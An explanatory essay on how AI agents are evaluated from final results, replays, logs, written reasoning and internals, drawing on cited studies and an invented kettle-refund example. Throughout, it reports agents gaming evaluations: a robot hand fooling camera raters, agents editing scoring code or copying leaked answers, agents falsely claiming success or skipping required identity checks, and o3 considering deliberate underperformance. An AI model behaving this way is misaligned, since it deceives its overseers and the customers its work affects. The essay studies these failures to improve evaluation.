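# What evaluators miss when they judge AI agents only from recordings

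## What an agent's run leaves behind, and who judges it

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as clicks, commands or movements, to complete a task. Developers, safety institutes and customers need to know whether an agent did its task properly, but they seldom watch it work. They mostly judge a run afterwards from what it left behind, such as a finished file, a video or a list of commands. A run's trajectory is its sequence of observations and actions. The record is whatever someone stores from the run and shows to an evaluator, and it can make the run look better than it was.

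OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. It announced a method, developed with DeepMind, for training simulated robots on the judgements of raters, who watched short clips and said which they preferred. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The raters could not easily judge depth from the picture, and OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene. The announcement gives only this one example and no count of how often it happened, so it is evidence that this can happen but not of how common it is.

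### How comparing clips trains an agent

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the method behind the robot hand in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The method is a form of what researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards behaviour that human raters prefer.

The method runs as a loop. The agent acts, at first at random. The software cuts pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a rater marks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each moment of behaviour a number, and the numbers across a clip add up to a score. If clips A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

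e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a chance of about 73%. The software adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, assuming that raters answer at random a tenth of the time. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, then trains the agent to do whatever the reward model scores highly. Clips of the agent's new behaviour then go to the raters, and the process repeats.

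This method is appealing because it takes little human time. Raters needed three to five seconds for each comparison and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. In simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons and nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward. For Atari games they used 5,500, with more mixed results. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

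The reward model learns what raters prefer when they watch a clip. If a hand in front of the object looks the same as a hand around it, raters will judge the two equally, and the agent has no reason to learn to grasp the object, which is harder. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. Asking for fresh comparisons throughout training fixes some faults. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score. Fresh comparisons would not have fixed the robot hand's behavior, because each new clip came from the same camera.

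### What a run can leave behind

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. A customer asks for a 40-pound refund on a faulty kettle, and the agent pays it and closes the ticket. The shop's policy requires an identity check before any refund.

The **final result** is the quickest thing to judge. An outcome check tests only that result, and a program usually does the checking. Here the program looks for a 40-pound refund on the order and a closed ticket, finds both, and passes the run. Such a check is very easy to run but harder to write correctly. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built checking programs for 33 desktop applications and tried them on 450 simple tasks. The programs disagreed with an AI evaluator on 159 of these tasks, and the researchers attributed 76 of the disagreements to faults in the programs. An automatic repair procedure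 fixed 68 of the 76.

A **replay** is video, screenshots or game footage of what the agent visibly did. In the example, it shows the order page, then the refund form, a confirmation message and the closed ticket. Identity checks at this shop run in the background, so the replay would look the same whether or not one took place. A rater or an AI judge reviews the replay. An AI judge is a model that receives a record of a run and judges the run.

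A **log**, or transcript, is the written record of instructions, actions, tool outputs and reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the inputs the agent receives before it acts, the loop of actions and responses that follows, and the final submission and its grading. In the example, the log lists every command the agent sent to the shop's software, and none of them is an identity check.

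Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test for nearly the same task. The test requires that the refund be processed and the ticket resolved, and it also searches the log for a call to an identity-checking tool. The kettle run would fail this test. However, the guide warns against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches the test's designers did not foresee.

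In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents reach a good result but miss a required step. They gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, the agent must file a dispute over a payment and also tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation. Two runs can leave identical dispute records even if only one of them gave that notice. Of 840 runs, 69.3% passed the outcome check, but only 13.8% passed both that and a check of the procedure. An evaluator who looked only at results would therefore have wrongly judged 55.5% of runs to be good. How bad those runs were is open to argument, because the researchers turned the regulations into requirements themselves and failed a run for a single missed item. They also say that failing their check is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The size of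 the gap depends a good deal on that strictness, but a less strict check would still find one, since some of the missing steps are plain omissions like the notice.

Logs are long, and the time it takes to read them depends on how closely someone reads. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equal to dozens of pages. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it infeasible to review every transcript by hand for cheating and used AI reviewers to help. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of errors in industrial workflows, people spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled every step of 305 computer-use runs from the screenshots, actions and reasoning, which took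 5 to 20 hours per run and more than 5,000 person-hours in total.

AI judges did the same labelling for much less money, between 3 and 82 US cents a run. The most expensive judge was nearly as good as a second human at deciding whether a step completed part of the task, with an agreement score of 94.3 out of 100 compared with the human's 97.6. It was much worse at deciding whether that part was possible in the software being used, scoring 61.9 compared with 91.6.

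The **world state** is the condition of the files, accounts, databases or objects that the agent acted on, whether or not the record shows it. In the example, the payments ledger contains two refunds of 40 pounds because the payment service timed out, repeated the request by itself and reported one success. No screen displayed the second refund, and the log contains a single refund command. The outcome check queried the shop's payment data, but it looked only for a correct refund and did not count refunds. Anthropic's test, as sketched, has the same flaw. Payment errors of this size do occur, though not necessarily by this route. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers reading logs found agents that had refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

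A program can read the world state directly wherever the software exposes it. When Wei and colleagues asked people to judge 120 finished runs, the results from a program inspecting the state matched the human verdicts on 113, and those from an AI judge working from the list of actions and selected screenshots matched on 95. Some of the AI judge's mistakes involved tiny visual differences, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones. The comparison somewhat favours programs, because the researchers had already set aside 17 tasks that a program could not fully check, such as ones where success depends on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right boxes.

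**Written reasoning**, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an action or answer. It is usually part of the log, and it can help explain why the agent acted as it did. The kettle agent might have written that the customer's email address matched the order and that this was enough to confirm identity. Or it might have written that the check would slow things down and nobody would notice if it was missing. The actions are the same in both cases, but a shop deciding whether to keep the agent would want to know which it was. Kirgis and colleagues rate this part of the log highly because intentions often appear there before they appear in actions. However, the text could also fail to mention the identity check, in which case the reader learns little.

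The **internals** are the numerical activity inside the model's network while it runs, as distinct from any text it writes. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that activity represents. In the kettle case, they might find signs that the rule about identity checks was active in the network when the agent failed to apply it, which would suggest that the agent disregarded the rule rather than lost track of it. They would find nothing about the second refund, because no information about it reached the model. Internals also take the most work to read for their length. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its method took a few hours of human effort on prompts of only tens of words, and still captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

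Logs and saved internals are recordings too, rather than the agent's actual process. Somebody decided which events the software would log, and in the kettle case that choice left out the payment service's repeated request. Even the agent's instructions can be hard to recover, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, because they may be scattered across the test, the software around the model and the model's provider. A two-second clip and a full log differ in how much of the run they hold, so the distinction between process and recording is a matter of degree.

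### Three ways to go wrong

An evaluator can misjudge a run because the record never contained the evidence. An evaluator who has only the replay or the log can't find the second refund by reading more carefully or using a better AI judge, so somebody has to open the ledger. Researchers have also worked out mathematically what can happen when an agent learns from raters who see only part of a run.

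The evidence may instead be **in the record and go unnoticed**. Anyone with the log could in principle discover that the kettle agent skipped the identity check, but they would have to know the policy and notice that the check is missing from dozens of pages. Recording more wouldn't solve this problem and may worsen it by adding pages to read.

Or training may have **shaped the record to please its judge**. Suppose the shop retrains its agent on raters' scores for replays, and the raters like short runs that end on a confirmation page. The agent will tend to drop whatever makes a run longer. If a closing note with the words "identity confirmed" scores well, the agent may learn to write it whether or not it checked. Such mistakes concentrate where the judge is weakest, so the agent's ratings can go up while its conduct gets worse.

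These can occur together. With the robot hand, the picture gave raters too little sense of depth, and the hand learned in training to exploit that. In a more recent case, the pictures did contain the evidence. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores eight camera frames from each attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead trained the arm on the simulator's own signal of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

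The open upper drawer is visible in the frames, but the reward model scored opening it nearly as high as opening the right one. Most of the untrained arm's failures achieved very little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above them, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the improvement but missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues counted these failures from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the reward model never received. The effect carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of 120 trials before this training to 24.2% after it.

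Luo and colleagues addressed the problem by removing information from the picture, whereas OpenAI had added some with its white lines. Before the reward model scored the frames, they redrew them with every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and the rise in wrong-drawer failures shrank to 1.9 points, again within the margin of error.

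## The case for judging by results

The robot arm in the drawer experiment did better when it learned from the simulator's signal that the task was complete. People who favour outcome checks apply the same reasoning to evaluation. They argue that if a program can check whether the task is done, nobody needs to judge how the run looked.

### How a final-state check works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. The agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline. It has a policy document and tools that read from or write to a database. A second model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees.

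One of these customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her script tells her to choose whichever saves more money and to ask what she would save each way. The check then works like this:

1. Before any run, the designers write down the change to the database that a correct run would make. Here it is one command, which returns the bottle to Davis's credit card. They also write down what she must be told, which is the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64 dollars.
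2. The agent talks to the customer and uses its tools until the customer ends the conversation.
3. A program compares the final database with the one that the correct command would produce. It gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise.
4. The program searches the agent's messages for the two amounts and gives 1 if both appear and 0 otherwise.
5. It multiplies the two numbers, so the run passes only if both are 1.

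An agent that exchanges the chair fails, and so does one that returns the bottle and also changes Davis's address. An agent that looks up her order three times or asks needless questions passes, because neither action changes the database.

Most of the work goes into writing the tasks. If a script doesn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer may pick a different card each time, so two correct runs can leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with one model and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. They say this careful preparation is slow but makes grading fast, with no need for human judgement.

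### Why results might be enough

A customer who books a flight through an agent wants a seat on it. Anthropic's guide uses this example to define an outcome. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Such announcements are often false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the 1,730 that failed the check, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task. These false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can look at a simulated phone and see whether it works. Advani sorted the closing messages by their wording, and a hand check of 200 agreed with 91.5% of the labels. AI judges that read such runs tended to accept a confident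 ending, but an agent's wording can't change the result of a database comparison. Step 4 of τ-bench does depend on the agent's words, though, so an agent that mentioned both of Davis's amounts but mixed up which was which would still pass.

Judging by results also leaves the agent free to choose its own method. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. Kirgis and colleagues, who disagree, sum up the strong version of this view as "a win is a win". It holds that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has shown ability, and that evaluators should not dictate how it works.

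The last advantage is cost. A program can grade a run almost for free and gives the same database the same verdict every time, so developers can repeat a test after every change. They can also repeat each task, which matters because agents are inconsistent. Yao and colleagues measure this with a figure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

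C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Measuring this takes at least eight runs of each of 115 tasks, or 920 conversations. At the 8 to 12 minutes a run that people needed in the study of industrial workflows, grading them by hand would take roughly 120 to 180 hours for a single model.

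### What a score can hide

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, compared their findings with reports from safety organisations, and made a table of ways that scores mislead. The selection below covers the main kinds.

| What happens | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the answer | Web agents found a test's own dataset online and copied from it | Too high |
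| The agent takes a shortcut | Coding agents read a later version of a project that already contained the fix | Too high |
| The agent alters the scoring | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success | Too high |
| Tools are missing | Installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% | Too low |
| The grading is faulty | A scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark | Too low |
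| The model refuses | Models declined cybersecurity tasks, and the test counted this as failure | Too low |
| The agent breaks a rule | Nearly 40% of the tasks that web agents completed in one study involved policy violations | None |
| The agent makes a costly mistake | A coding agent that deletes a whole branch of a project scores the same zero as one that makes a small syntax error | None |

Most of these entries show that something can happen, but not how often. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), the source of several entries, does give some counts. It ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used AI to search some of the logs. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, it found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer on a dataset website or in a research paper. Obstacles, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file,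 were much more common. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of those agents would presumably have failed anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how many failures were undeserved.

Scores can be far too low. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The grader had rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks gave results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Because the software also changed, grading faults don't account for the whole rise.

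Another of Anthropic's examples weakens the claim that outcome checks leave agents free to choose their method. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer, but the test marked it as a failure. An agent judged by a final-state check can use many methods, but it has to reach the end state the check's designers had in mind.

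### Broken rules behind perfect scores

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined how often agents break rules in runs that receive a perfect score. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and check a log against them. They applied it to 424 runs of τ²-bench by three models. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect score.

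In one perfect run, a customer named Sophia had seven flight reservations and suspected that some were mistakes. The agent found the clashes and cancelled the two she chose, and the database recorded the refunds. AgentPex flagged four subjective or overly polite remarks, including one that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also flagged four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, which the agent's instructions forbid. It marked the agent down for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, a step from a plan that AgentPex itself had generated for the task.

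Few airlines would call this a bad run. The 83% figure comes almost entirely from one of these faults, combining text with a tool call, which made up 449 of 723 violations and occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. Only 12 runs were free of it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs contained it, and at most two of the 48 flagged runs were flagged only for something else. The rule can matter, because an agent that announces a cancellation in the same message as the command does so before the result comes back. But often the text only tells the customer what the agent is about to do. GPT-4.1 broke this rule 29 times and o4-mini never did, so the 83% mostly reflects one older model's tendency to combine text with tool calls.

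AgentPex did find more serious faults. Claude did arithmetic 11 times without the calculator tool its instructions required, and it skipped verification 30 times. On seven occasions o4-mini changed a customer's account without the required authentication, which is close to what the kettle agent did. These counts include both failed and successful runs, so they don't show how many runs with perfect scores contained a serious fault. Sharma and colleagues ask whether skipping the calculator for an easy sum is a bug or a sensible way to save a tool call. They also warn that developers will stop paying attention if a tool reports lapses in style alongside security failures.

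Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, provide better evidence because they leave out such trivial faults. They disqualified a successful run of τ-bench if the agent:

- acted against the policy or misstated it;
- claimed to have done something it had not done;
- misreported data from the database;
- disregarded the customer's stated wishes or left a direct question unanswered.

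Between 27% and 78% of the successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 failed this stricter standard. If an agent tells a customer about a rule that doesn't exist, the customer has a real complaint even if the database is correct. The range is less certain because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three agents. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand and also found faults in the benchmark, including quirks in the simulated customer that let some runs succeed by accident.

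### Code that passes its tests

Programming seems ideal for outcome checks because software either runs or it doesn't. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives agents reported problems from open-source projects. A program then runs tests on the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code). The patch passes if it makes the tests that failed before succeed without breaking others.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the people who maintain these projects would accept such patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a change to a project.) The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

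This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before it.

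METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their work. The maintainers also lacked the automated tools they normally use for review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of rejected patches may well differ for current models.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's standards. They rejected others because they broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the reported problem, failures the tests had missed. They reached all these verdicts by reading the finished patch, without a log of how the agent had made it. METR's finding therefore counts against relying on a narrow set of tests, but it does not show that anyone needs to examine the agent's process.

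### Would better tests be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a properly built benchmark would remove much of the need to read logs. They doubt that anyone can build one, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Better tests can reduce the need for logs more for some faults than for others.

Checks on the final state work well when that state is wrong in a place where nobody looked. A program that counted refunds would have caught the kettle customer's second payment. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets designers combine database comparisons with programs that test a particular condition, such as whether the customer's phone has service, or look for expected actions in the run. But according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most τ-bench tasks leave the checks on actions and communication out of the main score.

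Designers can also prevent much of the cheating in the table by keeping answers, later versions of the code and the scoring program out of the agent's reach. But they often need a log to learn that the cheating is possible. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the code history left by earlier attempts. The company does not take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Logs can also reveal grading faults, and they helped Kirgis and colleagues find errors in half of τ-bench's airline tasks.

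A broken rule that leaves the final state unchanged is harder to catch. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return Davis's bottle without asking her to confirm, against the shop's policy, and still get full marks. One remedy is to have a program check the agent's steps as well. ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents that use tools, does this by scoring intermediate milestones and forbidden events, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Such a check can be as easy to run and repeat as a database comparison, and a confident closing message can't influence it. But it no longer checks only the outcome, and a badly chosen milestone would penalize an agent for taking a valid route.

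The other remedy is to change the task so that breaking the rule leads to a bad result. A designer could add an impostor who asks for the refund on the kettle. An agent that skips the identity check would then pay the wrong person, and the ledger would show it. Many procedural rules exist because of cases like this, so a varied enough set of tasks can expose an agent that tends to ignore them. This works well for a developer choosing between agents, but it doesn't help a shop that wants to know whether yesterday's refunds went through proper checks, because the shop can't add impostors to refunds that have already happened.

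Sometimes the way an agent gets a result is harmful. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. The agreed price is the same in both cases, so checking it can't reveal the threats. A defender of outcome checks could fairly reply that the other party's treatment is also a result, and that the test should have measured it. But someone would then have to ask the other party or read the conversation, so the check would save much less work.

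Tests of results can't detect a difference that exists only in the agent's reasoning. In a case Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 considered, in its written reasoning, doing badly on purpose in a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. A model that never considered it would have produced the same result, so someone who cares only about results can say that nothing went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and o3 might make the other choice under different conditions. More checks of results would reveal this only if one happened to recreate those conditions.

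## The case for judging from replays

Anyone who watches a replay can see many faults that a test of results misses. In the OSWorld-Pro tests, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 occasionally completed every part of a task but also took irrelevant actions, sometimes for more than 50 steps. A replay also shows how far a failed run got, which a score of zero does not.

An evaluator needs very little access to make a replay. A customer can record the screen while an agent works, even if the supplier keeps the model, its instructions and its written reasoning private.

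Raters can also be more flexible than an automatic check. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a task in which a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The automatic check accepts only the park's name by itself, so it fails an agent that correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, though any rater would pass that answer.

### The Standardised Test Suite

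Researchers at DeepMind turned to replays because they could not write tests for most of what they wanted their agents to do. The agents operated in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D home in which one player makes up an instruction or question and the other carries it out or answers. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* that even a test for "lift" has to specify how high the object must go, which may depend on the object. Answers to a question such as "what are you looking at right now" are even harder to score with a program.

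People could instead judge each agent while playing with it, but this took about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, or more than 180 hours. Players also tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, which made the scores hard to compare.

The Standardised Test Suite replaces live play with recordings:

1. The researchers choose scenarios from recordings of two people playing together. They picked ten in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering questions about colour. In one scenario, the first player tells the second to touch a particular candle with a pillow.
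2. The software replays the beginning of the scenario with the agent in the second player's place. The agent receives what that player saw, and the software makes it repeat that player's actions.
3. At a fixed moment, for example just after the instruction, the agent takes over and acts by itself for a set time. The first player does nothing from then on.
4. The software repeats this ten times for each scenario, which produces 1,600 videos per agent.
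5. Raters watch the videos, skipping backwards and forwards as they like, and mark the first moment at which the agent succeeds or fails.
6. The agent's score is the percentage of videos marked as successes.

One agent failed the candle task by picking up a yellow candle and touching a cushion with it. Besides the failure, the video shows the researchers that the agent had evidently understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not how the parts of the instruction fitted together.

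Evaluating an agent from replays took less than a sixth of the human time that live play took. With 25% fewer raters, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month. It could also evaluate its best agent, which was too large to run at the speed live play requires.

### What 90% accuracy means

To check the raters, Abramson and colleagues mixed in reference videos for which they already knew the right verdict. The raters achieved close to 90% balanced accuracy on these. Balanced accuracy averages the raters' performance on good runs and on bad ones:

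(share of good runs judged good + share of bad runs judged bad) / 2

Ordinary accuracy can mislead when one kind of run is rare. If only 5 runs in 100 are bad, a rater who passes everything without watching is right 95% of the time. That rater's balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% on the good runs and 0% on the bad ones.

Suppose raters with 90% balanced accuracy judge 1,000 runs, of which 50 are bad. Different mixtures of errors could produce that 90%:

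| Good runs judged good | Bad runs judged bad | Bad runs missed | Good runs wrongly failed | Share of failed runs that are really bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 100% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 0 | 190 | 21% |

In the first row, the raters mark 140 of the 1,000 runs as failures, but only 45 of those are bad. The agent appears to fail 14% of the time when the true rate is 5%. Someone would have to review the 140 again to find the real failures, though that is much less work than reviewing all 1,000.

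Abramson and colleagues found this problem when people rather than agents attempted the scenarios. They reviewed 100 attempts that raters had marked as failures and attributed 41 of them to the rating rather than to how the person played. The rater had made a mistake in 11 cases and been too strict in 15, and the answer was ambiguous in the other 15.

Rating errors do less harm when the aim is to rank agents, which is what the suite is for. If raters are right about 90% of good runs and 90% of bad ones, an agent with a true success rate of p receives a score of

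0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Agents that succeed 50% and 60% of the time would score 50% and 58%. The gap shrinks by a fifth, but the order stays the same. This assumes that raters make errors at the same rate for every agent. That would not be true of an agent like OpenAI's robot hand, whose failures looked like successes on camera.

### Watching compared with taking part

Before building the suite, DeepMind tested whether agents do as well with a recorded partner as with a live one. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), its researchers had agents follow instructions from recorded players and, separately, from people playing live. The best agent succeeded 57.02% of the time with recorded partners and 59.01% with live ones. The four agents in the live test ranked in the same order with recorded partners. The researchers suggest that live partners may have helped slightly by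 keeping out of the agent's way.

However, raters scored both sets of runs from recordings, so the result shows that a recorded partner is a reasonable substitute for a live one, but not that people who interact with an agent would judge it as viewers do. The researchers also left out two kinds of instruction, "hand me" and "do two things in a row", because a recorded player can't respond to what the agent does.

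The 2022 study provides a better comparison because its live players did the judging. Abramson and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking of the agents matched the ranking from live play, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The Standardised Test Suite scored 0.81, a set of tasks with programmed tests scored 0.64, and a measure of how well the agents predicted human players' actions scored 0.46. All the agents were variants of one design, and some were deliberately weakened, such as one that could not see. Differences this large are easy to rank, so agreement may be lower for agents of similar ability.

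### Judging how an agent moves

Replays can reveal differences in how agents act, even when the agents perform equally well. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) studied how people judge whether movement in a video game looks human. Each of 192 raters watched six pairs of short videos of a character heading for a target. In each pair, a person controlled the character in one video and an AI agent did in the other. Raters chose the video that looked more like how a human would navigate in the real world, explained their choice and said how certain they were.

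The researchers tested three agents, with a separate group of raters for each. All three had learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds on average, so a speed test would have rated them about equal. Against two of the agents, the median rater picked the human in five of six pairs. Against the third, the median was three of six, no better than guessing. The researchers had noticed that the first two agents swung the camera, hit walls and moved slowly, so they trained the third with penalties for these faults. They also let it turn in smaller steps.

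Milani and colleagues then analysed 395 of the raters' explanations. The most common cues were:

- how smooth the movement was;
- whether the character responded sensibly to its surroundings, for example by collecting useful items;
- whether it seemed to be pursuing a goal.

Raters who were usually right tended to associate smooth movement with people, while those who were often wrong were more likely to associate it with machines, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. Certainty was a poor guide to accuracy, since raters reported the same median certainty for one of the agents they could usually detect and for the one they could not.

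Experience with games made no measurable difference either, perhaps because everyone knows what walking looks like. Some of the disagreement may have come from the question. A few raters considered how a person would walk in real life, and others considered how a player would steer a character. The researchers couldn't tell which the rater meant in 40 of 53 sampled explanations. Evaluators who judge from replays still have to define what counts as moving well.

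### When the replay is long

Those videos lasted seconds, and the raters only had to choose between two of them. Understanding a longer run takes much more effort. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, gave ten pairs of experienced players a 16-minute replay of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each side builds bases and armies. They told each pair that one side was an AI with some flaws, and asked them to make sense of its decisions and note the important ones. The pairs could move around the map, pause, rewind and look up what each side was building.

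The two people reviewing each replay took an average of 33 minutes 42 seconds, ranging from about 21 to 61 minutes, including some discussion and note-taking. Their combined time was more than an hour per replay, about four times the length of the game. Rating in the Standardised Test Suite was fast partly because raters answered one narrow question about a short clip.

Even at this pace, the pairs missed things because so much happened at once. They had to choose which part of the map to follow, and some noticed new buildings only later. Three pairs never rewound and took between 21 and 30 minutes, but they ignored many events. The slowest pair rewound constantly, and one member still complained about not being able to keep track of everything.

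The supposed AI was a human professional, whose game the researchers used because they could not find a good enough AI player. Most participants believed the player was an AI, and one remarked that it "must have been programmed" to behave in a certain way. Participants noticed that it sometimes acted like a human, but one took this for an AI trying to imitate people. Being told that the player was an AI shaped how they explained its behaviour.

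### AI judges of screenshots and actions

AI judges can now do much of this watching, at far lower cost. To test them, Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench from 1,302 runs by web agents using four models. Six experts labelled the runs for success, harmful side effects and pointless repetition. They saw the agent's written reasoning as well as its screenshots and actions, so they had more information than a pure replay gives. On a subset of runs labelled by two experts, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

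The researchers then compared 12 AI judges with the experts. They focused on precision, the share of runs judged successful that really were. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. In one case, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought the cereal. Precision depends partly on how often agents succeed, so the same judges would have scored higher on more capable agents, which fail less often.

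The benchmarks' own programmed tests had a precision of 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. The AI judge with the highest precision recognised 83.1%. These misses affected the overall scores. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites, the experts found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 55.1% of the time. The programmed tests put its success rate at 30.8% and an AI judge put it at 64.1%, which was too high but closer to the experts' figure. Both methods wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, which scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL in the experts' assessment.

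Later judges have done better on fairly simple tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents. The most accurate judge, at 90.9%, was a simple one that received the instruction, the actions and up to 48 screenshots, but not the agent's reasoning. That is about as good as the human raters, who agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. In a separate test with only three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning improved one model's accuracy by less than two points and did not improve another's. For tasks like these, a replay seems to contain most of what a judge needs. But the choice of judge matters, since the weakest combination of model and method was only 76.4% accurate.

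Longer tasks with small mistakes are harder to judge. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing computer tasks with a median length of 121 steps. They wrote the instructions in closely related pairs and recorded a run for each instruction. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced competent runs that did the wrong thing, such as drawing a logo with a pentagon when the user had requested a triangle. When the researchers withheld the instructions from one AI judge, it called 98.9% of the runs successful, whether or not they had swapped the instructions.

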